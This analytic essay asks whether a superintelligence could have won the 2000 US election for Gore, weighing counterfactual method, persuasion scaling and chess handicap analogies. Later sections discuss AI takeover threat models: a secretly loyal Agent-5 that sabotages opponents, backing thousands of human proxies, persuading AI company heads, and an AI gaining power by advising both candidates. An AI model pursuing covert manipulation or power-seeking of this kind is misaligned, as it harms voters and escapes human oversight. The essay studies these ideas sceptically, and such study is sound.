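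Imagining alternatives can create a different error. In 2001 Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Some experts divided the worse endings into specific ones, such as a limited war in the Caribbean or a nuclear exchange, and considered each in turn. They judged the worse endings much more likely than did experts who considered them as a single group. When the researchers added these estimates to the probability of peace, the total was more than 100%. Detailed stories are easy to believe one at a time, and people rarely check whether the probabilities they assign are consistent. Someone who invents ten ways a superintelligence could have changed the result in Florida will probably be too confident that one would have worked.

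### The superintelligence claim by the same standards

The earlier version of the question, in which only Gore's campaign gets a superintelligence on 1 June 2000, is clear enough to meet the first of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria. It specifies the change, the date, the resources and the result, which is a rise in Gore's chance of winning from 0.5 to at least 0.9.

The idea of a superintelligence in 2000 has more trouble with cotenability. The economist Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the 19th century without railways, partly because someone would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that any theory of invention good enough to predict earlier cars would probably also predict railways. A superintelligence in 2000 raises the same difficulty, but Pearl's method avoids it by adding the machine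 to history directly, without explaining how it was invented. Both Fearon and Virmajoki would allow that.

But the scenario has a second conflict. It assumes that the machine can complete about 430,000 telephone conversations a day and that voters won't hear about it until after the election. Within days, reporters would be asking how a campaign with a known budget could employ so many fluent callers. The claimant has to assume either that the secret gets out or that the machine makes far fewer calls and moves fewer votes, and then recalculate.

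The scenario plainly fails the rule about minimal rewriting, because a superintelligence in 2000 is as far-fetched as Napoleon's missiles. This isn't a serious fault by itself, for the reason Virmajoki gives, but it leaves us without a real comparison group, which is more damaging. To test the claim that the butterfly ballot made Gore lose the election, we have to imagine removing the ballot, and thousands of absentee voters in the same county had voted without it. To test the claim about a superintelligence, we have to imagine adding one, and no electorate has ever had one. In the earlier terms, the claim about the ballot is one of necessity and the claim about the superintelligence is one of sufficiency.

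The known statistical patterns don't support the claim much either. They suggest that campaigns rarely change votes in a general election, and the claim requires a net 1.9% of voters to switch. The patterns describe human campaigns, so they may not apply to a superintelligence, but setting them aside means replacing the evidence we have with an assumption about how persuasion improves with intelligence.

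King and Zeng's result applies directly to that assumption. In the British experiments on language models, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence corresponds to ten further tenfold increases. If the trend continues in a straight line, those increases add 16 points. If each one adds 20% less than the one before, starting with the first, they add 5.7 points. Both curves fit the existing data equally well, and the difference between them could decide whether Gore reaches 0.9. More intelligence might also work through some method that no current model uses, in which case neither curve is relevant. *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, a companion paper on the same methods, concludes that for some research questions "history contains insufficient information to be our guide", and the effect of a superintelligence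 on an election is one of those questions.

Of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, the last is the one that further research could bring the claim closer to meeting. It requires the linking principles to be testable elsewhere. Researchers can test whether more capable systems persuade better by telephone, whether repeated calls sustain the effect, and whether AI can identify persuadable voters before a campaign contacts them. Each result would make the evidence a little more relevant to a superintelligence in a national election. Even so, the more principles the claim depends on, the less likely they are all to hold. If it needs five, each 80% likely to hold given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

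The modest claim, that some lawful action open to Gore's campaign would have gained 538 more votes, does well by all these standards. It requires a tiny change, and ordinary campaigns have had larger effects on turnout. The ambitious claim fails them mainly because it extrapolates so far beyond anything anyone has observed. That failure isn't evidence that the claim is false, and anyone certain that a superintelligence could not have made Gore president is extrapolating just as far.

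## What the answer would show about superhuman political skill

Most people who ask whether a superintelligence could have made Gore president mainly want to know how far political skill can go. If the best politicians already do nearly as well as anyone could, a far more intelligent adviser would have little to add. A task's skill ceiling is the best performance that any agent, however intelligent, could reach at it. Tic-tac-toe has a low skill ceiling and chess has a much higher one, and people disagree about which game politics is more like.

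### Whether political genius exists

Sceptics point out that history has no clear case of someone who repeatedly rose to power in very different political settings. Famous politicians did it once or twice, and may simply have been the right person at the right time. Other supposed examples of extraordinary persuasion are also doubtful. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Very high levels of skill seem to be possible mainly in formal systems with clear rules and little noise, whereas politics is noisy and people resist anyone they suspect of manipulating them.

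The shortage of repeat winners is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone gets enough chances. Americans can't elect the same president more than twice, and few politicians start again in another country. Short records also make skill hard to detect. Imagine 1,000 campaign managers who each run five otherwise even races. Suppose 990 have no skill and the other ten are good enough to win 70% of the time. On average, about 31 of the unskilled managers and fewer than two of the skilled ones will win all five, so a perfect record wouldn't show which managers were good.

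Skill is also hard to see when both sides have it, because a contest between equally good teams looks like luck even if both are excellent. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* explains that professional sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams equal, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest person always won. Political parties replace losing candidates, drop unpopular policies and hire similar consultants, which probably has some of the same effect, though not by design. A superintelligence on only one side would end that equality, so we can't infer how it would do from the past rarity of dominant politicians.

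One reply to the sceptics is to point to Lyndon Johnson, whose talent seems obvious from Robert Caro's biography. As leader of the Senate in the 1950s, Johnson was famous for knowing what each senator wanted and feared. His record with voters is more ordinary. He lost his first Senate race in 1941. In 1948 he won the Democratic nomination for the Senate by 87 votes, and Caro concluded that his supporters had stolen the election. He became president when John F. Kennedy was assassinated, and won a landslide the following year as the incumbent. His career is good evidence that someone can be extremely skilled at persuading people they know well, but much weaker evidence about persuading an electorate.

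Another reply is that the sceptical argument holds for mass persuasion but not for persuading individuals. A message meant for everyone can use only a few broad facts about the public, and campaigns already know most of them. Individuals have left far more information about themselves online, and they have conflicting preferences that a persuader could exploit. If a machine could talk privately with every voter, mass persuasion would become individual persuasion repeated millions of times. In the British experiments described earlier, personal information added only 0.4 points on average, which is evidence against this reply for current systems.

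A related argument is that every effective salesperson or cult leader can persuade somebody, so a machine that combined all their methods could persuade almost everyone. If each of 20 methods works on 5% of people, and susceptibility to one is unrelated to susceptibility to the others, about 64% of people (1 − 0.95²⁰) would be susceptible to at least one. But if the same 5% are susceptible to all 20, combining them persuades nobody new. The machine would also have to find the right method for each person before that person lost patience.

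General intelligence correlates with success in almost every field, including among the very best performers, but only moderately and to a degree that varies by field. Some people infer a high ceiling from this correlation. Like the Swedish test scores, though, it doesn't show where the ceiling is, because the benefit could stop just above the human range or continue far beyond it.

### Room for improvement

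Sceptics who appeal to unpredictability have shown at most that prediction has limits. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that such limits don't imply that humans are close to them. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions whose experts perform well, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with those whose experts perform badly, such as parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. The experts who perform well tend to repeat the same task and get quick, clear feedback.

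A presidential campaign manager gets one result every four years, and hundreds of causes contribute to it. By Shanteau's standard, we should expect campaign managers to be poor at their job, however much better it could be done. A superintelligence would therefore have more room to improve on them, but it would have the same few elections to learn from. It could get faster feedback on smaller tasks, such as changing a person's opinion in conversation, and AI has already beaten elite debaters at this task in text.

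Another, more general argument is that real tasks rarely have a low limit on how well they can be done. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, if its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search them all for the best ones, and if the known rules don't let us prove that a given goal is impossible. Domains range from tic-tac-toe on paper, which is narrow, to the real world, which is rich. Even a real game of chess is richer than chess on paper, because a player can distract, bribe or drug the opponent.

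An election is a rich domain, so nobody can list everything Gore's campaign might have tried or prove that his position was hopeless. But many of the extra options in a rich domain are crimes, which the question excludes. And we can't conclude that a good strategy existed just because nobody can rule it out. People designing safeguards against a superintelligence need to allow for strategies nobody has thought of, but an estimate of Gore's chances should count such a strategy only if there is a reason to expect it to work.

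### Humans who took over states

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues from historical examples of ambitious humans, such as Lenin and Bonaparte, who took over entire countries. It denies that they were merely lucky. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and most dictators were unusually open about wanting power and ingenious in pursuing it. These traits are rare in the general population but common among dictators, which suggests that they help people gain power.

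They probably do help, but the argument is compatible with a tiny chance of success. Take a country of ten million adults in which 1,000 people have the necessary ambition and cunning, and one person becomes dictator. If there is a 50% chance that the dictator comes from the 1,000, each of them has a 1 in 2,000 chance:

0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005

An average adult has a 1 in ten million chance of success, so the traits make success 5,000 times as likely, but 1,999 out of 2,000 people with them still fail. Historians write about the one who succeeded, and this survivorship bias makes that person's methods look much more reliable than they were.

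The essay's answer is to back many human proxies. If each has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance, a superintelligence would need about 4,600 of them for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. They would have to be in many different countries, since rivals for the same office can't all win. Each proxy might also expose the whole operation. If the chance of that is 0.1% per proxy, the chance that at least one of the 4,600 does so is 99%. A superintelligence might select better people and hide its involvement better, but then its success would depend on those skills, and the historical cases would no longer establish how likely it is to succeed.

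These examples are also poor guides to elections. Lenin and Bonaparte seized power by force. Hitler's party never won more than 37% of the vote in a free national election, and he became chancellor because other politicians thought they could control him. These cases are better evidence that a determined person can exploit a collapsing state than that anyone can reverse a national vote.

A commenter on the essay, who had become more sceptical that superhuman persuasion would arrive soon, suggested that humans may have evolved to be very good at persuasion because it has affected reproduction for a very long time. There was little such selection for mathematical ability. The commenter therefore expected machines to surpass us in mathematics long before persuasion, but wasn't confident, because language models could already write good legal arguments. AI's success against the debaters is another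 reason to doubt this prediction, at least for typed conversation, and so is the fact that humans didn't evolve to talk to a million strangers at once.

### One genius or a million experts

The difference between a brilliant persuader and a very large number of good ones came up in a debate about the scenario in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025). In the scenario, the head of an AI company makes its most advanced system, Agent-5, secretly loyal to him. The system slightly sabotages his opponents and gives the media it controls a slight bias in his favour, and he gradually becomes the most powerful person in the world.

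One commenter doubted, with explicitly low confidence, that such subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of the takeover by more than about ten if Agent-5 was merely superhuman at politics. Another reader pointed out that Agent-5 comes from AI 2027, which rates it as "wildly superhuman" at politics and forecasting. The first commenter then found the scenario more plausible and estimated a more than 50% chance that manipulation by such a system would succeed.

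Even if an adviser could multiply a candidate's odds by no more than ten, it could raise their chance of winning from 1% to 9%, from 10% to 53%, or from 50% to 91%. The last of these is enough for the ambitious claim about Gore. Making a 1% candidate a 75% favourite would require multiplying the odds by about 300. The doubter was discussing a takeover of the world, so the limit of ten may not apply to elections. But someone can be very sceptical that a superintelligence could turn outsiders into favourites and still think it would nearly always win a close race.

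In another reply to the doubter, a reader argued that Agent-5 didn't need to be vastly superhuman, because it was a collective of millions. One robot would have to be an impossibly good fighter to defeat the US army, the reader said, but a million robots that fought as well as human experts could probably do it. Kastner similarly described Agent-5 as spread across the internet and adjusting its messages to each person's emotional triggers. Another participant objected that nobody had explained how slight influence over large groups would let an AI get specific people to do specific things.

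The sceptics' own point about salespeople supports the argument from numbers. If success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts, a million competent copies could do extremely well even if none of them were a genius. But the copies wouldn't add to each other's strength in a single call, as robots do in a fight. A voter who hangs up on one copy won't talk longer just because many others are available.

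Extra copies also add little to judgement if they make the same mistakes. Let σ be the typical error in one copy's forecast of an election, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ between copies' errors is 0.5, and one copy's error is σ, averaging four copies' estimates reduces the error to 0.79σ, and averaging a million reduces it to only 0.71σ. Copies of the same model working from the same polls might have a much higher correlation. A million experts could hold all of Gore's conversations, but deciding in June which voters to call might therefore still require something closer to a genius.

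### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

Nobody can say exactly what a superintelligence would have told Gore to do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that this needn't stop us from predicting the result. He couldn't guess Garry Kasparov's next move any better than an ordinary grandmaster's, but he could predict that Kasparov, then famous as the strongest chess player, would win. Similarly, a passenger being driven through a strange city by a friend can be confident of reaching the airport without being able to predict the turns.

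The passenger needs to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. We can stipulate that a superintelligence wants Gore to win and is an excellent planner. But stipulating that planning gives it enough control over an electorate would assume the answer. In the airport analogy, the driver already has enough control, because streets stay where they are and cars go where drivers steer them.

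One commenter on the essay observed that we know Kasparov can beat ordinary masters because he has done it so often, even though we know almost nothing about how he does it. A superintelligent campaign adviser has no such record, and its wins at chess or mathematics would be evidence only if the same ability carried over to elections. To predict its victories as confidently as Kasparov's, we would need to see it win many elections from varied starting positions, against opponents who were trying to stop it.

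A result can be predictable without being due to intelligence. A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later reposting of the essay, noted that we can't predict a single coin toss but can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads, even though coins aren't intelligent. Some election results are predictable in this way too, such as a win by a candidate who is 18 points ahead in October. We learn about the adviser's skill only if the adviser's candidate wins more often than we would expect from the state of the race.

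### Handicaps in chess

Chess players can measure how much skill makes up for a bad position by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. The blogger titotal played the program Stockfish in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* Titotal's rating was about 1,100, far below a master's 2,200, and Stockfish's was about 3,549. These ratings imply that titotal would win about one in 1.3 million games with all the pieces on the board.

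| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won nine games out of ten |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | First win after about 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too great for any level of intelligence. That general conclusion is surely right, since nobody can win with only a king, but the amount of material needed depended on the program. Stockfish looks for moves that would be best against a perfect opponent, and with a queen missing, all of those lose. Later programmers designed versions of another program, Leela, to exploit human mistakes. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a player now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen. titotal would presumably lose nearly all of them.

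The Jerusalem event tested Leela in slow games, with prize money to make the players try hard. Starting without a rook, it won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against opponents ranging from strong amateurs to an international master. It usually won by keeping the position complicated until the human overlooked something, and every human who beat it played at least 97% accurately, as measured by a computer. Similarly, if one kind of very capable adviser failed to change an election, that wouldn't show the limit of what an adviser could do. An adviser designed around the mistakes voters and opponents actually make might do much better than one that planned for the worst case.

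But time to think helped Leela Chess Zero's human opponents a great deal. Without its rook, Leela performed about 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones. Bush's campaign would have had five months to notice what Gore's was doing and respond. Chess also has thousands of games from the same starting position, which is why Leela can estimate that, without a knight, it would be evenly matched in slow games against a player rated about 2,600. Nobody has comparable data for a candidate who is five points behind.

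### A ladder of cases

A rough equivalent would be a series of elections that start from progressively worse positions. Imagining that a superintelligence wins them proves nothing, because the person imagining it has already assumed how persuasive the machine is. If people could run such elections, some results would be much more informative than others. The next table uses the earlier model, with a three-point standard deviation, to show what each candidate would need for a 90% chance of winning.

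| Case | Expected margin | Chance without help | Voters who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0 points | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Clear loss | −5 points | 0.05 | 4.4% |
| Landslide | −18 points | almost zero | 10.9% |
| Unknown candidate | about 1% of the vote | almost zero | about a third |

The last figure assumes that an unknown candidate takes votes equally from two major ones, and it allows nothing for uncertainty.

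Suppose one machine gives its candidate a 90% chance of winning, whether the race is nearly tied or the candidate is five points behind, and another machine has no effect. A win in a near tie is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely with the first machine, so it is weak evidence of skill. A win from five points behind is about 19 times as likely with the first machine. Five straight wins in near ties would provide about as much evidence, since 1.8⁵ is also about 19. A loss in a near tie is five times as likely with the second machine, so it is stronger evidence against skill than a win is for it.

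A powerful machine may win only narrowly. An article from the Future of Life Institute made this point about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning by at least half a point, and a larger margin didn't count for more, so its small leads may have concealed enormous strength. A campaign can't see the state of the contest as a Go player can, so an adviser would have to aim for a lead of about seven percentage points to be 99% certain of winning. Repeated wins by less than half a percentage point would be suspicious. In even races, five such wins in a row would happen by chance less than once in 700,000 attempts, and fraud would be a more likely explanation than persuasion.

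Overcoming a landslide would be far more impressive than winning a near tie. Walter Mondale lost to Reagan by 18 points in 1984, and no campaign experiment has found an effect close to the size needed to elect him. Failure in such a race would reveal very little about a machine's political power. A machine that could add eight points to any candidate's margin would win 99.6% of near ties but still lose a race like Mondale's more than 99.9% of the time.

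Electing an unknown candidate would be stronger evidence of superhuman political skill if the superintelligence did not choose the candidate. Outsiders sometimes rise quickly without a superintelligence, as Georgescu did in Romania, and a machine that searched a whole country for a gifted speaker with a popular cause might succeed mainly by finding that person. If an experimenter instead picked a citizen at random and the machine made that person president by lawful means, the result would be hard to explain without extraordinary skill at persuasion. One such success would settle the dispute about the ceiling on persuasion, but a failure would not, since the task may be impossible however well the machine argues.

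### From elections to power in general

If a superintelligence could have changed the result of a near tie, we would learn almost nothing about how powerful it would be, because ordinary causes can do the same. Gore probably lost the presidency because of a badly designed ballot in one county, which took no political skill. Reversing a landslide would mean that a machine could change the deepest political loyalties of a tenth of the electorate within months. It would then be reasonable to worry that it could also sway juries, legislatures and armies.

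Even that inference would need some caution, because voting for a different candidate takes little effort and carries almost no risk, while joining a coup or handing over a company's secrets can ruin a person's life. In the petition experiments, the AI versions that changed the most opinions were not generally the ones that got the most signatures, and signing a petition is still very easy. A machine might win elections easily and be unable to get people to take serious risks for it.

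If instead persuasion alone could not have won Gore the election, that would limit one of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list, in a contest with a fixed date, a single candidate and an alert opponent. It would not limit hacking, technology research or making money. An earlier version of Kastner's scenario had a military coup, which Kastner replaced because a superintelligence that could control robots well enough to defeat an army could probably also take power less crudely.

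If a superintelligence could not have changed the outcome, we would also learn little about whether it could persuade a few important people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who already expect AI to turn out well and whose products write software that runs almost everywhere. Persuading them may be easier or harder than finding 115,000 voters in Florida, but the margin in 2000 has no bearing on how hard it would be.

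An AI that wanted power rather than a Democratic victory could also have used the strategy of backing many proxies differently. If it had advised both Gore and Bush and gained the trust of both, the new president in January 2001 would have trusted its advice whoever won, and it wouldn't have needed to change any votes.
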